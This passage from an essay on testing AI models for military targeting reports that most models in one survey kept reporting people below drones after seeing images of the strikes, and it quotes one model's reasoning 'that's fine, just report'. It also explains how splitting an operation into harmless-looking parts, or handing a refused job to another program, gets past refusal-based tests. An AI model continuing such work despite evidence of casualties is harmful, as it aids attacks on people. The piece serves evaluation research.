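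Missing information does not fully explain the Vals results. In the long survey, models reported people and then saw pictures of what the strikes had done to them. Most continued, even though this is about as much evidence of an operation under way as a model could expect to get. In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the image looked like a scene with casualties, and added "that's fine, just report". A developer could train its models to stop on evidence like this without first solving how to verify users.

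### Tasks divided into harmless-looking parts

A user can also divide a task, as the Yemeni rocket developers did. This undermines the integral-part rule in particular, because the model may receive only one piece of the operation. It can happen without any intent to deceive, since military staffs routinely divide their work and the person who asks for a weather forecast may not know what it is for.

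A model's part can be small. In the survey, it only had to report whether people were visible below a drone. A rescue team would want the same answer, and without the pictures of the strikes there would be little in the task to object to.

Tests that score each question separately cannot detect this problem. Johns and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover deception or multi-step planning. Long simulations come closer. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* found that the average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use site rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in the crisis. But the model chose every action itself in those simulations. Researchers would also need to test whether a model, or a monitoring system with access to more of the account's history, can recognise an attack from its separate parts.

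Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey, writing for Opinio Juris, argue that tests of military targeting should cover the whole system, including the data, the interface, the staff and the pace of work. A model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may behave very differently when officers have seconds to deal with each of thousands of outputs. Likewise, if one model declines to rank targets and the staff pass the job to another program on the same screen, a benchmark would record a refusal, but the commander would still get the list.
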